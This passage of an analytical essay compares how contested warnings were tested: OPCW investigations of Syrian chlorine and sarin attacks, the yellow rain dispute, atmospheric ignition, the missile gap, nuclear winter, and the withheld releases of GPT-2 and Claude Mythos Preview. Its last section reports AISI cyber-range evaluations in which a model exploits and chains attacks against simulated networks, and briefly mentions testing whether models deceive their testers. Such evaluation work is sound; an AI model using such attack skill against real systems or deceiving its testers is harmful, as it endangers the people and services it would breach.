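| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

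The latest report, OPCW (2026), describes the method in the most detail. It concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder near a hospital built into caves at Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 identified people and affecting dozens more. The investigators began with four possible explanations. Someone other than the government might have caused real injuries by releasing a chemical, then planted a cylinder from an earlier attack. The attack might have been staged without any chemical, using an empty cylinder and people acting for the camera. An aircraft might have dropped the weapon, or someone might have delivered it in another way.

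They then looked for evidence that would fit some of these explanations and not others. The OPCW had held the cylinder since April 2017, so the team could measure its dents and compare them with more than 40,000 simulated trajectories. Chemists examined chloride in the corrosion inside the cylinder, changes in its paint and the loss of zinc from its brass valve to assess whether somebody could have staged the scene. The investigators compared all this with 53 witness statements, authenticated videos, satellite images and the medical symptoms. A hoax would have required more than a false statement or a moved cylinder, because the condition of the metal, the injuries and the flight records would also have had to agree.

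The team's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds" to believe, which is lower than a criminal court's. It has no power to compel evidence or convict anyone. It never reached Kafr Zeita, because the Assad government refused it entry and conditions were too difficult after that government fell. The Assad government had argued that using chlorine in an open valley would have been militarily futile. The investigators considered this argument and the government's other denials but could obtain no concrete information to support them.

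### The dispute over Douma

The attack on Douma on April 7, 2018 produced the longest argument about an OPCW investigation. Government forces took the town from the rebels within days, and the OPCW's fact-finding team reached the site two weeks after the attack. It found one yellow cylinder on a rooftop terrace above a hole in the concrete and another on a bed beneath a damaged roof. The team could not examine the bodies. It found chlorine compounds but no nerve agent. In March 2019 it concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

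Russia and Syria said that rebels and rescue workers had staged the event, and Russia brought Douma residents to The Hague to say that there had been no chemical attack. Then internal OPCW documents leaked. In one, the engineer Ian Henderson judged that the two cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Another inspector had complained in an email that managers' edits to an early report misrepresented the evidence.

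The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, had outside investigators look into the leaks and published their findings in February 2020. The inquiry covered the breach of confidentiality, not whether the Douma report was right. Arias said neither inspector was a whistleblower. According to him, Henderson had only assisted the fact-finding team and the other inspector had left before it did most of its analysis, so neither had seen all the evidence. This was a reason to give their conclusions less weight, but it didn't address Henderson's engineering argument.

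In January 2023 the attribution team gave a better answer. It had worked separately from the original fact-finders and hired its own ballistics and chemistry experts. It reviewed 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples, modeled how the cylinders struck the roofs and how the gas spread, and examined the staging theory directly. It concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that chlorine from one of them had killed 43 people it could identify. Russia and Syria rejected the report. The evidence favors the OPCW's account, mainly because those who say the scene was staged have never given an explanation for the 43 deaths that fits the medical and chemical findings. But the OPCW's handling of its own dissenters made its conclusion look less trustworthy than it was.

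### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebel forces drove Assad from power in December 2024. The new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised the OPCW full access, and its teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. By then Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW had information on over 100 more.

Progress was slow at first. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that samples from corroded, buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria had reported them, and the army opened an investigation. The inspectors had to leave the country in March 2026 because the regional war made it too dangerous to stay, and they returned in April.

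The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Syrian teams working with the inspectors found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin, at undeclared sites in the coastal and central areas. The find confirmed what the inspectors had suspected for twelve years. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the bombs were of the same type as those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta (United Nations, *UN / Syria Chemical Weapons*). The Syrian human rights advocate Fadel Abdulghany writes in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (2026) that the searchers also recovered hexamine, which he calls a "technical signature" of the Assad government's sarin.

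Arias said the discovery confirmed that the former government had "withheld information and unsuccessfully attempted to mislead" the OPCW, as quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. The OPCW had refused to certify the government's declaration, but it had not known where the missing weapons were, and Assad kept them until he lost power. Iraq's accounts had shown similar gaps, although Iraq turned out to have almost no weapons.

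The find is strong evidence about the Ghouta attack, because the theory that rebels were responsible required them to have both the sarin and the rockets, and inspectors have now found rockets of that type in the old government's secret stores. It still does not identify the unit that fired them or the person who gave the order. The find adds much less about Douma and Kafr Zeita, where the weapons were industrial chlorine cylinders. Many people outside the Syrian military can get these, so the case against the government there still rests mainly on evidence about helicopters and trajectories, and on witnesses.

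Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria* reports that Britain's representative told the Security Council the find showed Assad had lied in saying he had no active program after 2014. The weapons show that he kept an undeclared arsenal. The documents and laboratory work may show when his government made them, and so whether it was also producing new weapons after 2014.

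Russia's delegate told the Council on June 4 that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself, and he urged those celebrating to "cool their ardour" until someone had examined the findings in a depoliticized way, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Sharaa led a rebel group during the war, so his government has an interest in blaming Assad. That is a good reason to have inspectors present and to record who handled each item, but not to dismiss weapons that the OPCW has examined itself. By September, Russia and China were both commending Syria's progress in destroying chemical weapons materials, though Russia had not accepted the earlier attributions.

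In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the aerial bombs, its first verified destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014. The bombs belonged to a category that covers unfilled munitions and related equipment (Reuters, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*, 2026). Nakamitsu also reported that Syria had found another production facility and a chemical for making nerve agents. Syrian authorities were holding 18 suspects and preparing a first court hearing. By October they had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026).

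On November 24 Arias's successor, Sabrina Dallafior, told the OPCW's member states that early that month a team had identified more equipment it believed had served to make or use chemical weapons. Dallafior and Syrian ministers had agreed to speed up the work, according to Ibrahim (2026) in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, also for SANA. Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, reported that two days later Syria announced it had destroyed a first chemical missile from the old program under OPCW verification.

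The accounting of Syria's chemical weapons may never be complete. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, said in May that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration, and that he partly blamed Israeli air strikes. Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, to keep their contents from extremists. The strikes may have removed a danger, but they probably also destroyed evidence of what the sites had held.

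### Yellow rain

From the mid-1970s, Hmong refugees from Laos described aircraft releasing a yellow substance over their villages, after which people vomited, bled and died. Many Hmong had fought in a CIA-backed army against the communists who now governed Laos. Refugees from Cambodia, which Vietnam had invaded, told similar stories. On September 13, 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence that the cause was trichothecene mycotoxins, poisons made by molds that grow on grain. In a report to Congress the following March, he attributed more than 6,000 deaths in Laos and nearly 1,000 in Cambodia to Soviet-supplied weapons.

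The physical evidence Haig announced was one leaf and stem from Cambodia. Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, had found three trichothecenes on it, in amounts that officials said could not have occurred naturally. He later found the toxins in a few more samples, including blood and urine from people who said they had been attacked. Joseph Rosen, a Rutgers chemist, found them in a sample that ABC News had obtained. But the US Army's laboratory found no trichothecenes in dozens of samples, and Britain's chemical defense laboratory at Porton Down also found none. Refugees or guerrillas had collected much of the material and carried it over the border, often weeks after the supposed attack. Scientists had also taken few comparison samples from places where no one had reported an attack.

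Analysts found a great deal of pollen in the yellow spots. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added it to help the toxin stick or to carry it into the lungs. In 1983, Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues concluded that the spots were bee droppings. The pollen came from plants that the region's bees visit, and the grains had lost their protein, as pollen does when a bee digests it. The giant honeybees of Southeast Asia leave their nests in large numbers to defecate, and they can fly too high for people on the ground to see.

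Meselson went to Thailand in 1984 with the bee biologist Thomas Seeley and a Thai colleague, and a shower of yellow bee droppings fell on them. Chinese scientists had investigated a similar shower in Jiangsu province in 1976 and also concluded that it came from bees. When Meselson's group showed spotted leaves to Hmong refugees in a Thai camp, some of the refugees identified the spots as the poison.

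Defenders of the accusation replied that bee droppings do not kill people or contain trichothecenes. Officials also reported finding one of the toxins on a Soviet gas mask from Afghanistan. Many Hmong survivors were angry at the suggestion that they could not recognize bees, and asked what had killed their relatives. These are serious objections to the claim that nothing happened, but they don't make the yellow spots evidence of a chemical attack. Meselson's group suggested that the toxins in people's bodies might have come from moldy food, that some laboratory results might have been wrong, and that disease and conventional weapons could account for deaths. These explanations are possible, but nobody can check them for particular people who died in the mountains of Laos more than forty years ago.

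*Yellow Rain: The Story Collapses* (1987), by Julian Robinson, Jeanne Guillemin and Meselson, used declassified documents to show that the US government's own field team had struggled to confirm the refugees' accounts. The team, made up of State and Defense Department specialists, worked in Thailand from 1983 to 1985. When it reinterviewed witnesses, some withdrew or changed their stories. *Can an Attribution Assessment Be Made for Yellow Rain?* (2007), by Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer, reviewed a larger set of declassified records and concluded that the evidence strongly supported some use of chemical or biological weapons, but that a definitive judgment was impossible. The US government has never withdrawn its accusation.

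The bee explanation for the spots has held up well, and no one has found a munition containing the toxins, so the yellow material was probably not the weapon Haig described. Whether aircraft ever used some other chemical against the Hmong is still unknown. Either way, Haig's announcement was far more certain than one leaf could justify.

### Why Syria could be answered

A UN expert group had tried to investigate yellow rain in 1981 and 1982. Laos and Cambodia did not let it in, so it interviewed refugees in Thailand and studied samples of doubtful origin. In its final report, the group said it could not regard the allegations as proven but could not disregard the circumstantial evidence. The OPCW team that Assad later kept out was in much the same position but had better evidence. In Ghouta, doctors had drawn survivors' blood within days. Laboratories could match the sarin against chemicals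 Syria had surrendered, and a cylinder in a storeroom could still yield results nine years after it fell. The OPCW also kept asking questions, and its May 2026 report was the 152nd in a monthly series.

The change of government in Damascus then gave inspectors weapons and documents that laboratory work could not have supplied. A change of government does not always produce such evidence. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, evidence emerged about a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, but nothing comparable emerged about toxins in Laos. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet military had caused the outbreak, as the United States had suspected for years. Meselson, who had thought the Soviet story of tainted meat plausible, later led the study that traced the outbreak to a military facility. The lack of similar evidence about Laos counts somewhat against Haig's claim,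 but the party that took power there in 1975 still governs the country and has never opened its military records to outsiders.

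## Nuclear-age claims about dangers nobody had yet seen

The accusations about Iraq, Syria and Laos alleged existing weapons or past attacks. Other nuclear-age claims were about the future, so inspectors could not check them by visiting a site. During the Second World War, physicists asked whether an atomic bomb might set the air on fire. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would soon have. In 1983, scientists predicted that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet. Physicists largely answered the first question through theory before anyone exploded a bomb, and satellite evidence refuted the missile forecast within two years, but the smoke prediction is still unresolved.

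### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller warned that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released would heat the surrounding air and cause more fusions, and the reaction might spread around the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Robert Oppenheimer took a train to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the bomb would not produce the temperature or pressure required. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule out the reaction.

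Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose, mainly as X-rays that electrons give off when they swerve past nuclei. These X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The fire could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses.

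When the three did not know a quantity, they assumed the worst. They supposed that nitrogen nuclei fused every time they collided hard enough, and that every fusion released 17.7 million electron volts, the most that any common outcome could yield. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". An online essay, *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, finds that this factor was in the thousands at lower temperatures and fell to a minimum of 1.6 at billions of degrees.

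There was a margin of safety beyond the factor of 1.6, because the bomb would also have had to make the air that hot. The fast particles from the fusion reaction travel about 57 meters through air, so a smaller hot region would leak its energy. The essay estimates that the first bomb fell short of heating a large enough sphere by a factor of about 100 million. In a region that size, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would widen the margin. The report concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that the report still allowed a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. The report also called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

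The Trinity test of July 1945 showed that an explosion of about 20 kilotons does not ignite the atmosphere. The test could not safely have been the first check, because a mistake would have ended the world. It also did not show whether hydrogen bombs, a thousand or more times as powerful, might do so. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing reaction rates, without telling the experimenters why they were needed. Their measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity's, without igniting the atmosphere.

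A calculation of this kind can still mislead. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the real risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the report is seriously flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The risk is then just over one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

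Los Alamos scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo test to yield five megatons, but they had overlooked a reaction in lithium-7, which made up about 60 percent of the bomb's lithium. The test yielded 15 megatons and endangered crews on ships outside the computed danger zone, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Pessimistic assumptions about known reactions do not protect against an overlooked one. Wiescher and Langanke note that a reaction was also missing from the ignition report, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. That reaction uses up neutrons and cannot spread, but weapons tests roughly doubled the atmosphere's share of carbon-14 by the 1960s.

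The best-known probability from the episode, three in a million, probably has no basis in the physics. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had decided to stop the work if the chance of catastrophe exceeded that figure, and that the calculations came out slightly lower. Kent found no way to derive the figure from the 1946 report. Bethe, whom Kent reached through an intermediary in 2000, thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Compton probably did give Buck the figure, since he never corrected her account.

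People still cite the episode in arguments about AI. In a comment on a 2026 petition, Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the Manhattan Project had thought it might ignite the atmosphere and ran the test anyway. Zhao feared that AI developers racing against China would take similar risks. The essay on Zhao's comment replies that the physicists had first ruled out the danger by calculation. This is closer to the truth, but it overstates how settled the question was. The physicists had no measurements of the key reaction before Trinity, and Wiescher and Langanke write that the fear persisted throughout the weapons testing program.

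The people who checked the danger were also building the bomb, and the government kept their report secret until 1979. Teller had raised the alarm, helped write the refutation and hoped to build a much larger bomb. Outsiders would have had good reason to distrust this arrangement. But any physicist with the report can redo the calculation without relying on Teller's good faith, and Oak Ridge measured the quantity that Teller and his coauthors had to guess.

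Around 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Besides their theoretical arguments, physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. One group used the observed rate of exploding stars in a similar way to calculate that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below one in 50 million, which it called safe. Kent objected that with six billion people alive, this limit still allowed for an expected 120 deaths. A second group withdrew its own reassuring language after his criticism. Kent complained that physicists had decided for themselves how much risk the public should accept, and he wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help judge it.

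### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in the summer of 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) accepts that the intelligence agencies' estimates contributed to the alarm but attributes it mainly to the impression the Soviet successes made on everyone. That conclusion serves the CIA's interests by placing less blame on the intelligence agencies.

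Early in 1960 the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1961. The Air Force's intelligence chief expected a number near the top of that range, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*. The Air Force had an interest in high figures because it flew the bombers and would operate the land-based missiles that Congress might buy in response. The military historian Gresham writes that before satellites, the opinions of the armed services' intelligence branches often counted for more than the CIA's analysis.

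Politicians also gained from such claims. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the missile gap. The CIA's director told him that July that the estimates differed, according to Military Wiki. Historians still debate whether Kennedy believed his own warnings. The Soviet government also encouraged the belief because it wanted the world to think it had a large missile force.

In January 1961 the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, went through photographs from the Corona spy satellites themselves. Gilpatric firmly believed in the missile gap. The launchers for the Soviet R-7 missile were large enough to show up clearly, but the encyclopedia article *Missile gap* reports that the two men found none. The intelligence agencies were slower to change their minds, and the June 1961 estimate was still cautious. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying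 for the West, supplied documents about problems in the missile program, but they had little immediate effect because they conflicted so sharply with what analysts expected, according to Weapons and Warfare.

By September, better satellite coverage had forced the agencies to make what they called a "sharp downward revision". The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives the new majority view and the Air Force's dissent.

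| | Majority of agencies | Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast made in early 1960 for mid-1961 | 140–200 missiles on launchers | Toward the high end of that range |
| Estimate made in September 1961 of current strength | 10–25 launchers | About 50 |
| Forecast made in September 1961 for mid-1963 | 75–125 launchers | About 250 |

The 1960 forecast was therefore about six to 20 times too high. The new figure was still an estimate, because the agencies had good coverage of only a little more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had found two missile complexes in unexpected places, and many of the sites they had suspected were empty. The photographs also supported the earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. The agencies thought the Soviet leaders had probably decided around 1958 to build only a few of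 the cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a smaller model.

The Air Force still disagreed with the majority in September, but its own figure for mid-1961 had fallen from nearly 200 to about 50. The count made the earlier figure impossible to defend, but it cannot by itself show whether Air Force intelligence officers had slanted that forecast or had honestly expected the worst.

The United States was enlarging its own missile force during these years, but this did not remove any Soviet launchers, so the agencies could still compare the forecast with the result. A warning about a future AI system may never be tested this way if developers heed it.

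### Nuclear winter

Early research on the global effects of nuclear war dealt mainly with fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer. The atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks then realized that smoke from the fires might change the climate, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026) recounts. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that a large war between the superpowers could bring freezing temperatures in summer.

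*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) sets out the current version of the argument. Nuclear explosions start many fires in cities and industrial areas, and the fires produce black smoke. If hot air carries the smoke high enough, sunlight warms it and it rises further, into the stratosphere. Rain does not wash smoke out at that height, so the smoke can spread around the world and block sunlight for years. The ground becomes darker, colder and drier, and harvests fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

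Sagan concluded from this that a country that destroyed its enemy in a first strike might ruin itself through the climate, even if the enemy never fired back. Teller, by then at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". He argued that nobody could know how much the climate would cool, though he did not deny that it might. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate*, finds that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling ever since, while those at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. Ross considers neither side politically neutral, though he is more critical of the laboratories, which stood to gain from spending on weapons.

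Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told Congress in 1985 that the prediction of nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defense, both of which he already favored. Robock and colleagues credit the prediction with helping to persuade Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to end the arms race. Even if they are right, its political influence is not evidence that the physics was correct.

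In 1991, as war over Kuwait approached, Sagan and other supporters of the prediction also warned that smoke from burning oil wells might rise high enough to disrupt harvests across much of Asia. This forecast was soon tested when retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, which burned for months. The smoke darkened the sky and cooled the ground around the Persian Gulf, but most of it stayed in the lower atmosphere and soon came down. It did not disrupt Asia's harvests, and Sagan later admitted the mistake.

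This failure counts against the forecasters because they misjudged how high the smoke would rise, and the prediction of nuclear winter also depends on estimating that height. But it does not refute nuclear winter, because hundreds of separate well fires in a desert do not create the huge updraft of a burning city.

Forest fires have since provided better evidence. In 2017, smoke from Canadian wildfires reached the stratosphere, and satellites recorded it rising further as the sun heated it, according to research cited in Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update*. This confirmed that soot can keep rising in this way once it is high enough, but it did not show how much soot a bombed city would send up.

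Most later climate studies assume an amount of soot in the stratosphere and calculate what follows. In Robock and colleagues' summary, five million metric tons, which might come from a war between India and Pakistan, would cut world production of the four main crops by about 12 percent in the first year. With 150 million tons, from a war between the United States and Russia, about six billion people would starve. That estimate assumes, among other things, that international food trade stops and that people eat half of all livestock in the first year. Other research groups have found similar climate effects from similar amounts of soot. Their agreement is good evidence about what soot would do in the stratosphere, but not about whether it would get there.

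In 2018 a Los Alamos team simulated the fires directly and concluded that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not send up enough soot to change the global climate much. Robock and others objected that the team had modeled an area with too little fuel to produce a firestorm. Researchers can improve the estimates of how much fuel cities contain, but they cannot settle the disagreement by experiment, because that would require burning a city.

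*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent assessment that Congress requested in 2021, was the National Academies' first comprehensive study of the subject in 40 years. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, funded it. The committee did no modeling of its own, and its assignment excluded radioactive fallout. It traced the effects of a nuclear war from the choice of targets to the consequences for society and found that uncertainty accumulated at every step. The physics of the fires and their smoke and the way people would behave were among the least understood parts.

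The committee also found that many older studies had assumed far larger wars than present arsenals allow. Some had assumed that a country would fire all its warheads, although it was more likely to fire about half. The committee proposed four scenarios for future work, ranging from 2,000 warheads to one, and recommended that research groups run their models on common inputs and compare the results.

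Robock and colleagues present the study as echoing the 1980s view that smoke in the stratosphere would cause a nuclear winter, while Ross reads it as a cautious finding that too much is unknown to say what a given war would do. Ross's reading is closer to the committee's summary, which does not connect any of its scenarios to an outcome. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Robock and colleagues are describing what would happen once the smoke was in the stratosphere, and the committee's doubts are largely about how much would reach it. A UN panel will report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war, but it will also have no burned city to study.

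### What can be counted and what has never happened

The missile gap and nuclear winter were both claims about nuclear weapons, but satellite photographs overturned the first within two years, while four decades of research have not settled the second. Analysts could find and count launchers, but nobody has ever produced a nuclear winter, and governments are trying to prevent the war that would cause one. This difference matters more for checking a claim than whether it concerns nuclear weapons or AI. Inspectors could count AI chips much as analysts counted launchers, but the total would not show how dangerous AI is.

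It also affected how long interested parties could hold their positions. The photographs forced the Air Force to give up most of its estimate. The weapons laboratories and their academic critics have kept disagreeing since the 1980s because no observation has forced either side to concede.

Nobody had produced atmospheric ignition either, but physicists could largely rule it out because they had a well-tested theory of how hot matter gains and loses energy. Researchers have no comparable theory of how a highly capable AI system would behave.

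*Today's AI Threat*, a February 2024 article by Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war. It responds to a one-sentence statement from May 2023 in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think this comparison encourages people to imagine a sudden, total disaster, and that such all-or-nothing thinking made the nuclear arms race more dangerous. They see AI as a disruption that spreads through social systems in uncertain ways, and give disinformation, political polarization and synthetic media as examples.

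Their comparison of AI catastrophe to nuclear winter works well as a point about evidence, because nobody has seen either one, whereas Hiroshima showed what a nuclear attack does to a city. It describes the danger less accurately. The harms they list are already under way, so researchers can measure them directly, which is impossible with nuclear winter. A loss of control over an AI system might also happen suddenly, and then comparing it to a slow cascade would mislead people as much as comparing it to a nuclear strike.

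Nuclear winter also has stronger scientific support than the comparison suggests. Scientists can study its steps separately by measuring the soot from burning materials, tracking wildfire smoke and observing how the climate cools after volcanic eruptions. A skeptic can say which step is doubtful, as the Los Alamos team did about the height of the smoke, and others can work on that step. Researchers can also test parts of an AI warning, such as whether a model deceives the people testing it. But they do not agree on how much of this behavior would lead to a catastrophe, so comparing AI to nuclear winter makes the warnings about AI sound better established than they are.

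## GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview, two models called too dangerous to release

Some AI warnings concern a model that its developer has already built. Outsiders can test such a model if the developer gives them access, whereas nobody can produce a nuclear winter to test that prediction. OpenAI issued such a warning in 2019 about GPT-2, a text-generating model, and Anthropic issued one in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Both companies withheld their models from the public, and the press described the models as too dangerous to release.

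### What OpenAI feared in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, and the model could write coherent paragraphs. On February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI announced that it was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It released a much smaller version instead and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

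OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. These are real harms, but OpenAI had not claimed that the model posed a catastrophic risk. It also admitted that it was unsure whether withholding the model was right. Headlines called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", a phrase OpenAI's announcement had not used. MIT Technology Review presented the model as an AI for fake news, and a newsletter covered the release under the title *How to Share Dangerous AI*.

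In May OpenAI switched to a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time. The February version had been 8 percent of the full model's size, the next was about a quarter, and one published in August was about half. OpenAI then reported that its research partners had found GPT-2's output could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very difficult to detect. It also reported that it had found no malicious use of the versions it had published and that it knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model. It published the full model that November and said it had still seen no strong evidence of misuse.

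Critics of later AI warnings cite this episode as a false alarm that won OpenAI publicity. The company had defenders at the time. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that comparisons with Photoshop missed the point, because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

OpenAI was right about what GPT-2 could do, and its partners' tests supported its claims. But nobody recorded the wave of misuse it feared, even after anyone could download the full model, so there is little reason to credit the staged release for the lack of harm. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, because OpenAI did much of the monitoring itself and the generated text was hard to detect. OpenAI's concern about the technology in general held up better than its concern about GPT-2. More capable models later turned up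 in covert propaganda campaigns, some of which OpenAI itself reported in 2024. It is fair to conclude that OpenAI foresaw the kind of misuse but worried about it several years too early.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, together with Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations use the model to find flaws in important software. Its claim was more specific than OpenAI's had been. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, across critical infrastructure, and attributed this to the model's general skill at understanding and modifying complex software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) repeats the project's stated purpose of securing critical software "before increasingly capable AI models can be turned against it".

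The warning made a claim about what Mythos Preview could do. It also predicted that other models would soon do the same and that attackers would use them. Outsiders could check the claim about the model much sooner than the predictions.

By late May, Anthropic had about 50 partners, including Microsoft and Cisco. Partners could use the model for $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) it read and $125 per million it wrote. The British government's AISI also had early access. Most other people had to rely on what these organizations reported.

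A company that calls its product dangerously good at finding flaws is also advertising it. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, a post for Airbus's security consultancy, urged security architects to "look past the marketing". It is reasonable to suspect a marketing motive, but that motive cannot show whether the claim was true. According to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's account of the dispute, AISI's task was to find out whether the model was a real advance in hacking ability, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

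### The first outside tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with older systems. It published its results within a week or so of the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which required the model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

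The other kind used cyber ranges, simulated company networks where a model must link many steps into one attack. A range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure is little evidence of how skilled it is with industrial equipment.

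The ranges still had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

People read this result differently. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, took it as support for Anthropic's claim that the model was exceptionally good at finding flaws. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, wrote that it was not yet settled whether the model posed a fundamental threat to cybersecurity. Both readings are defensible, because Willison was judging the model's skill and Quinn was judging the danger. But a good score on AISI's tests could not confirm Anthropic's announcement that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in real software,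 because AISI's experts had built the weaknesses into the test ranges themselves.

AISI also limited each attempt on a range to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit. A score therefore depends partly on how much money the tester spends, and a failure may only mean that the tester spent too little.

Within weeks, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a level of cyber skill similar to Mythos Preview's. The Decoder reports that the institute saw such skills emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. GPT-5.5's result supported Anthropic's forecast that other models would follow, but it also made Mythos Preview look less exceptional. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished both ranges when AISI tested it in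 May.

### A network built to be hard

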